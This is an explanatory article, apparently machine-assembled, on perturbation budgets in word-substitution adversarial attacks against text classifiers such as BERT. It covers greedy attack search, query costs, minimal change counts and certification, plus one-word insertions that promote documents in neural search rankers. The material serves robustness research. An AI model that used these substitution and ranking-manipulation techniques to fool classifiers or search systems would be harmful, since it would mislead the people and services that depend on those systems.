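# Choosing how many words to change in adversarial attacks on text classifiers

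## What is a perturbation budget in a text attack?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed set. Some classifiers sort film reviews into positive and negative, and others sort news reports into world, sport, business and science. Most learn from labelled examples. Given a new text, they compute a score for each label and output the highest-scoring one.

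An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier answer wrongly, usually made by altering an input that it had classified correctly. The idea came from image recognition, where Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. In text, the most common method is the word-level attack, which replaces some words with others of similar meaning. Attacks that insert misspellings form a separate family. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give a short example of a word-level attack in *TextAttack*. A sentiment classifier that used BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but when "Perfect" was replaced with "Spotless", it rated the phrase as negative with 100% confidence.

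The model under attack is called the victim classifier. The perturbation budget is the limit on how much of the text the attack may change. For word-level attacks, it is usually a limit on the number of words, called a word budget. A limit is necessary because an attack that could rewrite the whole text could turn a positive review into a negative one, and the classifier's new label would then be correct.

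### The greedy attack, step by step

Many word-level attacks use some form of one greedy procedure. The standard version is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced as a baseline. It begins by measuring each word's saliency. The attack deletes the word, submits the shortened text to the victim classifier and records how far the score for the correct label falls:

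saliency of word i = F_y(x) − F_y(x without word i)

Here x is the text, y is its correct label, and F_y is the classifier's score for y. If deleting a word flips the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score. The attack then ranks the words by saliency and drops stop words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them tends to break the grammar.

The attack then works down the ranking. For each word, it collects up to 50 synonyms from a word embedding, which represents words as lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings are close together. It discards synonyms that are a different part of speech or that would lower the similarity between the old and new sentences below a set threshold. It substitutes each remaining synonym into the sentence and submits the result to the classifier. If any of these new sentences flip the label, the attack keeps the one closest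 in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the one that most lowers the correct label's score and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words before the label flips.

Suppose a classifier gives the seven-word review "A funny and touching film, beautifully acted" a positive score of 0.93 and counts anything below 0.5 as negative. The scores are invented, and each word has only two substitutes.

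| Word | Positive score without it | Saliency | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautifully | 0.71 | 0.22 | wonderfully, gorgeously |
| touching | 0.78 | 0.15 | moving, poignant |
| funny | 0.84 | 0.09 | amusing, laughable |
| acted | 0.90 | 0.03 | played, performed |
| film | 0.92 | 0.01 | movie, picture |

The attack starts by replacing "beautifully". "Wonderfully" raises the score to 0.95 and "gorgeously" lowers it to 0.81, so the attack keeps "gorgeously". With that word in place, "moving" gives 0.76 and "poignant" gives 0.69, so it keeps "poignant". Then "amusing" gives 0.61 and "laughable" gives 0.22, which flips the label, and the attack stops at "A laughable and poignant film, gorgeously acted". It has changed three words and used fourteen queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions (it scores "a" and "and" before dropping them) and six for the substitutes.

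Now suppose that replacing only "funny" with "laughable", with the rest of the review unchanged, would have given a score of 0.41. One change would have been enough, but the attack missed it because deleting "funny" had little effect on the score. Deleting a word measures how much the classifier relies on it, which is only loosely related to how much the available substitutes can change the score. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) makes the same criticism of greedy replacement in general, that it can change words unnecessarily.

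Ranking the words differently can reduce the number of changes. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) measures a word's saliency by replacing it with an "unknown word" marker, then weights the saliency by the largest score drop that any synonym of the word achieves. On the invented scores, if the marker acts like a deletion, this ranking puts "funny" first and the attack ends after one change. In the paper's tests on long film reviews with a convolutional network, ranking by saliency alone replaced 14.38% of the words, while the weighted ranking replaced 3.81% and reduced the classifier's accuracy further. However, the attack must try every substitute for every word before it can rank any of them.

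### The size of the search space

Testing every possible rewriting would settle the matter, but there are far too many. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the count for a text of W words with T substitutes each:

(T + 1)^W − 1

Each word can be kept or replaced with one of its T substitutes, which gives T + 1 options. Multiplying the options across W words and subtracting 1 for the unaltered text gives (T + 1)^W − 1 possible rewritings. The five replaceable words in the example, with two substitutes each, give 3^5 − 1 = 242 rewritings, which a computer could check immediately. A 20-word review with 50 substitutes per word gives about 1.4 × 10^34, and checking them all at a billion queries a second would take more than 10^17 years. Shorter synonym lists reduce T, but W is the exponent, so doubling the length of the text roughly squares the count.

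Most of these rewritings change many words. The number that change exactly m words is the number of ways to choose m positions, multiplied by T^m. The 20-word review has 1,000 rewritings with one change, 475,000 with two and 142.5 million with three. An attacker could therefore check every rewriting within a budget of one or two words, though two would take many more queries. Larger budgets require a heuristic. One such heuristic, TextFooler, averaged 166 queries per text when attacking BERT on film reviews of about this length.

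Search heuristics differ widely in how many queries they need. The ranked greedy attack needs a number proportional to W × T, because it fixes the order of positions once. A plain greedy search reconsiders every position after each change, so it needs a number proportional to W² × T. Beam search does the same for several partly altered texts at a time. Yoo and colleagues ran all of them against BERT on Yelp reviews, with substitutes from WordNet, a lexical database. The greedy attack with deletion ranking succeeded on 54.3% of texts at an average of 238 queries, plain greedy search on 63.2% at 1,480, and beam search with eight parallel texts on 67.3% at 9,674. An attack often fails because of its search method, so a failure does not prove that no adversarial text exists.

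### The word budget and the smallest sufficient change

A word budget limits how many words an adversarial text can change. The number it does change is its number of perturbed words, which *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) abbreviates to NPW. The budget can be a count k, which allows an NPW of at most k, or a share ρ of the text's W words, which allows an NPW of at most ρ × W, rounded down. TextAttack, Morris and colleagues' open-source toolkit for running such attacks, has a separate setting for each.

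The two forms give different limits when texts differ in length. A budget of 10% allows two changes in a 20-word film review and 88 in an 885-word news article, the average length in a fake-news dataset that Jin and colleagues used. In the seven-word example it allows none, since 0.7 rounds down to zero. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) kept only sentences of more than ten tokens from one dataset because very short ones left no room for an attack within their budget.

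A budget is the maximum an attack is allowed to change, and the attack can change less. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) allowed an attack that edits single characters to change up to 10% of the characters in a news text. With a modest confidence requirement, it changed 4.18% on average.

What a text requires is a third quantity, the smallest sufficient change, written m*(x). Let f(x) be the label that the classifier assigns to x, and let C_i be the set of permitted substitutes for word i. For a set of positions P and a choice c of one substitute at each of them, let x[P ← c] be the altered text. Then

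m*(x) = min { |P| : P ⊆ {1, …, W}, c_i ∈ C_i for every i in P, and f(x[P ← c]) ≠ f(x) }

m*(x) is the smallest number of words that must be replaced with permitted substitutes to flip the label. If no combination of substitutes flips it, m*(x) is infinite by convention. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) uses the same ingredients but covers the defender's side, where the quantity of interest is the largest number of substitutions that a classifier can resist wherever they fall. That number, the safe radius, is m*(x) − 1.

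In the worked example, m*(x) is 1, while the greedy attack's NPW was 3. The NPW of any successful attack is an upper bound on m*(x). An attack that fails within a budget of k establishes nothing about m*(x) unless it has tried every combination of up to k changes. The value of m*(x) depends on the list of substitutes as well as the classifier. Removing "laughable" from the list can only raise m*(x) or leave it unchanged.

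### Limits on similarity, substitutes and queries

Three other limits usually apply alongside the word budget, and published work sometimes calls any of them a constraint or a budget. An example command from the TextAttack toolkit sets such limits separately. It allows at most two changed words, requires a similarity of at least 0.8 between each word and its substitute, and requires both to be the same part of speech.

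The list of permitted substitutes determines what a single change can do. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that turning "good" into "bad" in "this was a good movie" changes the sentiment, so a classifier should change its label too. A one-word budget allows this change. They therefore required substitutes to have close embeddings and matching parts of speech, and barred stop words and other forms of the same word. Under those rules, they could build adversarial texts with one or two changes for only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. Other attacks use different rules. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), for instance, takes the ten closest synonyms within a fixed embedding distance. When Yoo and colleagues ran the same deletion-ranked greedy attack against the same BERT victim on the same Yelp reviews,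 changing only the source of substitutes and the accompanying checks, the success rate was 33.7%, 54.3% or 91.9%.

A similarity limit applies to the text as a whole. An encoder turns the original and the altered text into two lists of numbers, and the attack rejects the altered text if their cosine similarity falls below a threshold. This limit cannot replace a word count, because more words can change in a longer text for the same drop in similarity. In Jin and colleagues' results against BERT, adversarial versions of 20-word reviews changed about three words and had an average similarity of 0.65, while those of 215-word reviews changed about thirteen words and averaged 0.86. If an attack enforces such a threshold, the minimum in m*(x) covers only texts that pass it.

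The query budget limits how many times the attack may query the victim classifier. It affects the chance of finding an adversarial text, but not which texts count as acceptable. How useful each query is depends on what the classifier returns. In a soft-label attack, the attacker receives the classifier's scores, which are needed for the saliency ranking above. A hard-label attack returns only the predicted label. Deleting one word seldom changes the label, so the attacker usually learns nothing about saliency from a deletion. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, showed that an attack could still succeed by evolving a population of altered texts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TextHacker*, change many words at random to obtain an adversarial text, and then try to reduce the perturbation.

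*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places these two settings between two extremes. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model, including its parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial texts on substitute models and does not query the victim model during the search.

A small query budget limits attacks most on long texts. Liang and colleagues allowed 100 queries per text in the hard-label setting, and the best of eight attacks against BERT flipped the label of 9.7% of Yelp reviews. Those reviews average 133 words, so even a soft-label attacker would have run out of queries on a typical review before finishing a deletion ranking. On film reviews averaging 18 words, the best attack flipped 47.5% of labels.

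### Why one small number works for pixels

In image research, a single small number is usually the only limit on how an input may be altered. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, note that digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. They let every pixel change by at most ε. In their best-known demonstration, ε is 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the network's classification changes while the picture looks the same. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes images within a small distortion of this kind as visually identical, and gives 0.031, or 8 steps out of 256, as an example of such a distortion.

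This works because pixel values are nearly continuous. Thousands of tiny, invisible shifts can add up to a large change in the classifier's output, and the same ε works for different photographs. Ren and colleagues note that slightly shifting a word's embedding, by contrast, generally produces a vector that matches no word in the vocabulary. The smallest possible change is therefore to replace a whole word, which anyone comparing the two texts can see. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* notes that two texts are indistinguishable only if they are identical.

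A word budget limits how many words an attack may change, while the substitute list and the similarity threshold limit how far each change may go. An image budget instead lets every pixel change and limits the size of each change. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) defines an adversarial text as one that fools the model and meets a chosen set of linguistic constraints, which may concern meaning, grammar, overlap with the original, and whether a reader would find the text suspicious. A word budget constrains overlap, and how well it also enforces the other constraints has to be tested with human readers.

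### Success rate and modification rate

Nearly every evaluation reports the attack success rate and the modification rate, also called the perturbation rate. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts whose label the attack flips. The modification rate is the number of changed words divided by the number of words in the text, and studies usually report its average. In the worked example, the greedy attack changed three of seven words, a modification rate of 43%. The single change to "laughable" would have made it 14%.

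The TextAttack documentation shows how the figures relate in a small run of DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, against a recurrent neural network that classified film reviews. Of 200 reviews, the classifier got 43 wrong before any attack, and the toolkit skipped those. It attacked the other 157 and failed on 29.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 157 / 200 | 78.5% |
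| Attack success rate | 128 / 157 | 81.5% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 29 / 200 | 14.5% |

The attack changed an average of 15.5% of the words in a review, or about three words, since reviews averaged 18.97 words. It made 32.7 queries on average. The documentation attributes these averages to "157 successful attacks", which must be a mistake because only 128 succeeded.

Checking the denominator can help explain why two studies report different success rates. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides the number of flipped labels by the size of the whole test set, including the texts that the classifier had already got wrong. By that formula, the same run has a success rate of 128/200, or 64%. The average modification rate can also mislead, because it normally covers only successful attacks. An attack that stops after one change will have a very low modification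 rate, and only its success rate will reflect the texts that needed more changes.

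## Why does the number of words needed differ between texts?

Whether a set of changes flips a label depends on how strongly the classifier favours that label and how far the changes move its scores. A simple additive model combines the two. For a classifier with two labels, let the margin M be the correct label's score minus the other label's score, using the raw scores that the classifier computes before converting them to probabilities. Let e_i be the largest fall in the margin that any permitted substitute for word i can cause, and number the words so that e_1 is the largest, e_2 the next largest, and so on. If each change has the same effect whatever else has changed, then

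m*(x) = the smallest k for which e_1 + e_2 + … + e_k ≥ M

where a tie counts as a flip.

Suppose two film reviews each have a margin of 2.0, which corresponds to 88% confidence. In the first review, one word has a substitute that lowers the margin by 2.4, so changing that word is enough and m*(x) is 1. In the second, the best substitute for each word lowers the margin by 0.5, so it takes four changes to bring the margin to zero and m*(x) is 4.

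The number of changes the second review needs depends on its margin and the available substitutes. Two changes would be enough if the margin were 1.0, or if the list offered substitutes that each reduced the margin by 1.0. If only three of the review's words had substitutes, no combination would flip the label and m*(x) would be infinite.

### The classifier's margin

If the effects of word changes stay the same, a larger margin requires more changes, so the classifier's confidence is an obvious way to guess which texts are vulnerable. Raina and Gales (2023) tested this in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*. Like m*(x), their measure is the minimum perturbation for each text, but it is a distance between embeddings instead of a number of words. They called a text attackable if this distance was below 0.15 and robust if it was above 0.35.

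They then tried to predict which film reviews were attackable for Electra, a pre-trained language model. One method picked the reviews on which Electra was least confident. This scored an F1 of 0.244, where 1 would mean finding every attackable review with no false alarms. The other method used small neural networks trained on attacks on three other models, without using Electra, and scored 0.461. Confidence therefore misses much of what makes a review easy to attack. The confidence method was almost as good as the networks at identifying robust reviews, though, scoring 0.448 against 0.476.

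### Whether the evidence sits in one word

The two invented reviews have equal margins, but the first depends heavily on a single word. Some tasks probably produce more texts of this kind. *CERT-ED* (2024), which studies provable robustness, suggests that sentiment labels are especially sensitive to the presence or absence of single words such as "not". Similarly, in *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) think their attack succeeded on long reviews by replacing only a handful of words because the classifier, unlike a human reader, relied on a few keywords.

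A word's saliency helps to locate such evidence, but it only weakly predicts the result of replacing that word. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) found a correlation of only 0.26 between the average saliency of the replaced words and success in adversarial texts written by people. Average saliency therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation in success.

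An example from Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), who introduced the Reversible Jump Attack, shows that the most salient words are not always the best ones to replace. The classifier labels the text "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers" as negative. Ren and colleagues' weighted-saliency attack replaced the three most salient words, changing "not" to "really", "movie" to "photo" and "hate" to "dislike". The label stayed negative, even though the sentence now began "I do really like". Replacing only "because" with "as" flipped the label, although "because" had a saliency of about zero.

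### Text length

A longer text gives an attacker more positions to choose from, which can only lower m*(x) if the margin and the existing effects stay the same. But a longer text may also repeat its evidence, which can raise the margin and leave each word with less influence. The additive model does not determine whether m*(x) rises or falls overall.

Li and colleagues attacked BERT on texts of very different lengths, using TextFooler and their own BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from the predictions of a second BERT model. The word counts below are approximate because they are the average share of words changed multiplied by the average text length.

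| Texts | Average length | Changed by BERT-Attack | Changed by TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 43 words | 15.4%, about 7 words | 22.0%, about 9 words |
| Yelp reviews | 157 words | 4.1%, about 6 words | 12.8%, about 20 words |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 words | 4.4%, about 9 words | 6.1%, about 13 words |
| Fake-news articles | 885 words | 1.1%, about 10 words | 11.7%, about 104 words |

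The fake-news articles are about twenty times as long as the AG News items, but BERT-Attack changed only about three more words in them, so its modification rate was much lower on the longer texts. TextFooler's counts follow a different pattern, and IMDB reviews took fewer changes than the shorter Yelp reviews. Each row of the table is also a different task, so the table cannot isolate the effect of length. Still, the results are evidence against the assumption behind a percentage limit, that the number of words needed is proportional to length.

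Attacks can also fail on very long texts for reasons unrelated to m*(x). In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) collected 1.5 million successful attacks by twelve methods on six datasets. Several methods, including TextFooler, failed on texts of more than 1,000 words. Each attack could make at most 500 queries per text, too few to score every word in such a text by deleting it.

### The substitutes available

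An attack can use only the substitutes its rules allow, so a text can be easy for one attack and hard for another. Raina and Gales ranked the same texts by minimum perturbation under TextFooler and under BAE, which takes its substitutes from a language model. Across three models and two datasets, the rank correlations were between 0.03 and 0.17, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The two attacks also measure distance differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

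Raina and Gales ran four attacks on film reviews, each with its default rules. Individually, the attacks fooled BERT on 64% to 81% of the reviews it had classified correctly, but at least one of the four succeeded on 96%. Raina and Gales attribute this to each attack permitting a different set of altered texts. The attacks also use different search methods, so some may have failed on a review because their search missed a permitted text that would have fooled BERT.

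Removing substitutes makes an attack harder, as the additive model predicts. BERT splits rare words into pieces, and Li and colleagues tested a version of their attack that skipped these words. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other, the average share of changed words rose from 7.9% to 9.3%, and fewer attacks succeeded.

### The task and the model

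When Ren and colleagues attacked word-based convolutional networks, the share of words they replaced varied widely by task. They replaced 3.8% of the words in film reviews, 16.8% in news items with four possible topics, and 25.4% in questions and answers with ten. They also found the attack less effective on the tasks with more than two labels. Both results may arise because many words in a text often indicate its topic (a football report may name teams, players and a score), but they did not test this.

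Attack results can vary more between tasks than between models. In Asthana and colleagues' collection, the FasterGenetic attack succeeded on 66% of comments from news sites and 11% of IMDB reviews. Over all attacks, the success rates against the three models ranged only from 61% for XLNet to 66% for RoBERTa, but all three are pre-trained language models of the same general type. When Li and colleagues attacked an older network called ESIM on MNLI, they had to change 21.7% of the words, compared with 7.4% for a large version of BERT.

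The number of words needed also depends on how the classifier was trained. Li and colleagues retrained a BERT classifier on adversarial texts, keeping the same architecture, and attacked it again on the same texts. Its accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1%, and the average modification rate rose from 8.8% to 10.5%.

### Interactions between words

The additive model assumes that a change is worth the same whatever else has changed. Classifiers such as BERT read words in context, so this is often false. In "not bad", the effect of replacing "bad" depends on whether "not" is still there. For two changes i and j, the interaction is

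I_ij = Δ_ij − (Δ_i + Δ_j)

where Δ_i and Δ_j are the falls in the margin when each change is made alone, and Δ_ij is the fall when both are made. Under additivity, I_ij is always zero.

In the review "A superb film with a wonderful cast", again with an invented margin of 2.0, replacing either "superb" or "wonderful" alone lowers the margin by 0.3, because the other word still supports the positive label. Replacing both removes all the praise and lowers the margin by 2.2, so two changes flip the label. The additive model predicts a fall of only 0.6, so I_ij is 1.6. A ranking based on deleting one word at a time would also place both words low.

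Interactions between changes can also increase the number of words needed. Suppose the margin is 2.0 and two changes each lower it by 1.2 when made alone. If both remove the same piece of evidence, together they may lower the margin by only 1.3 rather than 2.4, and the attack will need a third change.

When word substitutions interact, sorting the single-word effects and adding them up no longer gives m*(x). Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that finding the best set of two or more substitutions would require an exhaustive search over all combinations. They use greedy search instead, which earlier work had suggested was a good enough approximation.

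### How often one word is enough

Attacks that can change several words often change only one. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, counted such cases among successful attacks on a BERT classifier. They used texts from AG News and from MR, a dataset of film reviews averaging 32 words. One of the attacks they tested, CLARE, uses a language model to generate its changes. They also built SP-Attack, which is limited to changing one word.

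| Attack | Success rate, AG News | One-word share of successes, AG News | Success rate, MR | One-word share of successes, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |
| SP-Attack | 82.7% | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |

The one-word shares cover only successful attacks, so the two MR columns must be multiplied to get shares of all attacked reviews. TextFooler found a one-word change for about 36% of them, CLARE for about 60% and SP-Attack for 93.5%. All three attacks found fewer one-word changes on AG News, which fits the other evidence that topic labels take more words to flip.

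SP-Attack first finds the 50 words that flip the most texts, then tries them at every position in the new text, whether or not they are synonyms of the words they replace. Among the altered texts that flip the label, it picks one that is fluent and close in meaning to the original. An attack counted as successful only if the sentence similarity was above 0.8. These rules restrict individual words less than TextFooler's do, so part of the gap between the two attacks comes from the substitutes they allow. Human raters still judged that 93% of SP-Attack's altered film reviews kept their original label, against 69% for TextFooler. On AG News, the figures were 87% and 80%.

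Xu and colleagues define two measures of this weakness. Let D⁺ be the set of texts x, with correct labels y, that the classifier f labels correctly. Let V be its vocabulary, and let S(x, w) be all the texts that result from replacing one word of x with w. The single-word flip capability of a word is

κ(w) = the share of texts in D⁺ for which some x′ in S(x, w) has f(x′) ≠ y

A κ of 0.2 means that the word, placed in the right position, flips one text in five. The robustness of the classifier to one-word changes is then

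ρ(f) = 1 − (the average of κ(w) over all words w in V)

This is the share of text-word pairs in which the word cannot flip the text's predicted label from any position. Neither measure accounts for fluency or meaning.

Calculating κ exactly for BERT meant trying every word in every position, which took 197 hours of GPU time on AG News and 115 on MR. On AG News, 95% of vocabulary words could each flip at least 6.5% of the texts, and words in the top 0.1% flipped as many as 38.7%. The corresponding figures for MR were 12.4% and 49.4%. The resulting ρ was 90.9% for AG News and 83.8% for MR.

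Attacks can succeed often even when ρ is high, because an attacker needs only one of the roughly 30,000 words in the vocabulary to work. For the same reason, the two measures respond to training at different rates. After Xu and colleagues retrained BERT on texts with one-word changes, its estimated ρ on AG News rose from 91.5% to 97.4%, while SP-Attack's success rate fell from 82.7% to 33.7%. On MR, ρ reached 99.8% on training texts, but SP-Attack still flipped 61.8% of the test reviews.

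### One-word changes in search ranking

A similar weakness appears in neural rankers, which order search results by relevance to a query. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried to promote documents by inserting or substituting one word. They chose the word whose embedding is closest to the average embedding of the query's words. Their strongest method used the ranker's gradients to select 20 promising positions, tried the word in each and kept the best.

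This method succeeded on 91% of documents with a BERT ranker on the TREC Deep Learning 2019 queries, a standard test set, and on 65% with a ranker called monoT5. Putting the word at the start of the document succeeded on 57% with either ranker. PRADA, an attack that changes many words, succeeded on 97% with the BERT ranker but altered 12.3% of each document.

Success here means any rise in rank, even by one place. This can be much easier than flipping a label, since a document only has to outscore the one ranked just above it. With the BERT ranker, the strongest method raised documents by 13 places on average. Moving a document into the top ten would often require a larger change in score, and perhaps changing more words.

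Documents ranked between about 40 and 80 out of 100 were the most susceptible. Karmakar and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this separately, that the highest-ranked documents already have nearly the maximum relevance score, while the lowest are too far from the query's subject for one word to help. In the additive model, the same word would then add less to the score at both ends of the list.

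### An attack's count is only an upper bound

Almost all the word counts above come from attacks, so each is only an upper bound on m*(x) under that attack's rules. The count can be well above the true value if the attack misses an interaction or uses a poor position or substitute.

A poor search can make an attack seem to need many more words than it does, as comparisons that vary only the search show. Ren and colleagues attacked a recurrent network on film reviews averaging 326 words, using only synonyms from WordNet. Replacing words with randomly chosen synonyms until the label flipped changed 17.8% of the text on average, or about 58 words. Choosing the most damaging synonym for each word and replacing words in the paper's weighted order changed 3.4%, or about 11 words. Li and colleagues varied only the order of replacement, in a test on MNLI with BERT-Attack's substitutes. Starting with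 the most salient words changed 8.8% of the text, a random order 12.2%, and starting with the least salient 15.0%. The averages may not cover exactly the same texts, since the better searches also succeeded more often, but the permitted substitutes were the same within each comparison, so most of the extra words reflect the search.

Certification gives a lower bound on m*(x). It usually relies on a smoothed classifier, which *CluCERT* (2025) defines as one that outputs the label the original classifier most often gives to randomly altered copies of the text. If the majority for that label is large enough, changing d or fewer words cannot change the output, so m*(x) is at least d + 1. *MaskPure* (2024) reports results for RanMASK, an earlier method that hides random words. On AG News, the median guarantee was one word when RanMASK hid 40% of the text and five words when it hid 90%, while accuracy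 fell from 96.2% to 91.1%. These guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier, so an attack on an ordinary BERT classifier cannot provide the matching upper bound.

### The source of the claim that the optimum varies

Ni and colleagues justify an attack with no preset number of changes by stating that "the optimal NPW varies with different target texts", citing Michel and colleagues. Ni, Sun and Liu (2023) had already made the same statement in *Fraud's Bargain Attack*, citing the papers on BERT-Attack and on weighted saliency.

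The work by Michel and colleagues does not show that the best number of changes differs between texts, because they never looked for the best number for a given sentence. They studied machine translation, and their main experiments allowed three substitutions in every sentence. In a separate test, people rated how well altered French sentences kept their meaning, with equal numbers of sentences containing one, two and three changes. This test was meant to find which automatic similarity measure agreed best with the ratings.

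The other two citations are more relevant. Both attacks stop as soon as the label flips, and their average modification rates differ widely between datasets, as one would expect if m*(x) varied. But the averages don't show how individual texts differ, and each is an upper bound that depends on the search. The "optimal" number in the claim is also ambiguous. In both papers that make the claim, the goal is an adversarial text that stays close to the original in meaning, and the best text by that standard may change more than m*(x) words.

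Xu and colleagues calculated exact values of κ for another purpose, but these values provide better evidence. If an attack may use only one substitute word w, in any position, κ(w) is exactly the share of correctly classified texts with an m*(x) of 1. They tried every position, so the result does not depend on a search heuristic. For a word that flips 38.7% of the AG News texts, the other 61.3% need at least two changes or cannot be flipped with that word. The classifier, the task and the permitted substitute are the same for all the texts, so the difference must come from the texts themselves.

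## What does a fixed limit on changed words do?

An attack that limits how many words it can change usually applies the same setting to every text, even though texts need different numbers of changes. The setting may be a number of words, a share of the text's words, or a share with a minimum number. Several of the best-known attacks don't limit the number of changed words.

### The limits in published attacks

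The table gives the word limits in TextAttack's recipes, which are the toolkit's ready-made versions of published attacks. It also gives the limit for WordScoreAttack, a misspelling attack from *MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022). An attack has a fixed order if it ranks the words once and then works down the list. PWWS is Ren and colleagues' weighted-saliency attack.

| Attack | Limit on changed words | Fixed order? |
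|---|---|---|
| Misspelling attack of Pruthi and colleagues | 1 word by default | No |
| HotFlip, word-level version | 2 words | No |
| WordScoreAttack | 10 words in the main tests | Yes |
| A2T | 10%, but at least 4 words | Yes |
| Genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, and a faster version | 20% | No |
| BERT-Attack | 40% | Yes |
| Attack of Kuleshov and colleagues | 50% | No |
| TextFooler, PWWS, BAE | None | Yes |
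| CLARE, particle swarm attack | None | No |

Ebrahimi and colleagues state no word limit for the word-level version of HotFlip. They report only that their successful examples had one or two changes. TextAttack's HotFlip recipe sets a maximum of two and quotes that result in a comment.

BERT-Attack's 40% limit comes from the paper's author, who gave this figure for most datasets in correspondence quoted in the TextAttack recipe. The paper describes the limit as a cut-off in the ranking, so the attack tries only the most important words. The recipe counts the words changed, so it can go further down the ranking if some words have no acceptable substitute. It also requires a similarity of at least 0.2 on every dataset, whereas the author used thresholds of 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and 0 to 0.2 for datasets like MNLI. The current TextAttack documentation gives a default of 8 substitutes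 per word, down from the paper's 48, to keep running times manageable. Results from the recipe may therefore differ from those in the paper even on the same classifier.

TextAttack's recipe for the genetic attack, which evolves a population of altered texts, applies the same 20% limit to classification and entailment, as does its recipe for the faster version. TextAttack's code for the attack of Kuleshov and colleagues allows changes to half the words, although the toolkit's overview of constraints omits this limit. The same recipe treats an attack as successful once the original label's score falls below 0.7. With two labels, an attack could therefore succeed by lowering that score to 0.65, even though the text would keep its original label.

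The attacks without a word limit have other constraints. TextFooler has the part-of-speech and similarity checks described earlier. PWWS has fewer constraints. In its TextAttack recipe, the only ones are that replacements must come from a list of synonyms and that the attack may not change stop words or change the same word twice.

### Stopping at the flip and changing exactly k words

A limit of k can mean two different things. Most attacks treat it as a ceiling: they make one change at a time, stop as soon as the label flips, and give up if it has not flipped after k changes. Other procedures change exactly k words in every text. Let x_j be the text after the attack's j-th change. With a ceiling, the number of perturbed words is

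NPW(x) = min { j ≤ k : f(x_j) ≠ f(x) }

and the attack fails if no such j exists. A procedure that changes exactly k words always has an NPW of k, and it succeeds only if f(x_k) ≠ f(x).

In the worked example from the first section, the greedy attack flipped the label with its third change. With a maximum of five changes, it would still stop there. If it had to change exactly five words, it would also replace "acted" and "film", and the modification rate would rise from 43% to 71%.

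The difference also affects averages. Suppose nine 20-word texts flip after 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 changes, a tenth never flips, and further changes never undo a flip.

| k | Texts flipped | Average NPW when stopping at the flip | Average NPW when changing exactly k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 of 10 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 of 10 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 of 10 | 3.2 | 10 |

Both procedures flip the same texts here, but at k = 10 the exact version changes about three times as many words. In practice, it may also flip fewer texts, because a later change can interact with earlier ones and restore the original label.

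TextAttack's ranked searches stop once the classifier's prediction flips. The documentation describes them as making changes "until goal is reached or search is exhausted". In the TextAttack code, the beam search used by the HotFlip recipe also stops when the attack succeeds. If HotFlip flips the prediction after changing one word, the text therefore has an NPW of 1, even though the recipe allows two changes.

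Changing exactly k words is more common when researchers need a controlled amount of change or a fast procedure. Michel and colleagues made three substitutions per sentence to control the amount of change. Ebrahimi and colleagues needed a fast procedure for adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial texts generated during training. For each training text, they computed the gradients once and immediately applied the character changes with the highest estimated effect, setting the number of changes to 20% of the number of characters.

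This training reduced the success rate of their character-level attack from 98.2% to 69.3%. They attribute most of the remaining failures to the attack used for testing, which was stronger than the one used for training because it ran a beam search, recalculating the gradients as it went.

### Do ranked attacks preset the number of changes?

Ni and colleagues, who proposed Fraud's Bargain Attack, criticise most existing algorithms for taking "a preset number of perturbed words (NPW)" from the top of an importance ranking. They argue that this number is hard to choose in advance because the best value varies between texts. This would be a strong objection to an attack that changed exactly k words, but attacks that stop as soon as the classifier's prediction changes preset at most a maximum.

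The criticism does not apply to all seven published attacks that Ni and colleagues used for comparison. In TextAttack's versions, A2T, BERT-Attack and the faster genetic attack have a limit on changed words, while BAE, CLARE, PWWS and the particle swarm attack have none. The paper cites two attacks when it says that presetting the number is difficult, but one of them, PWWS, has no preset number.

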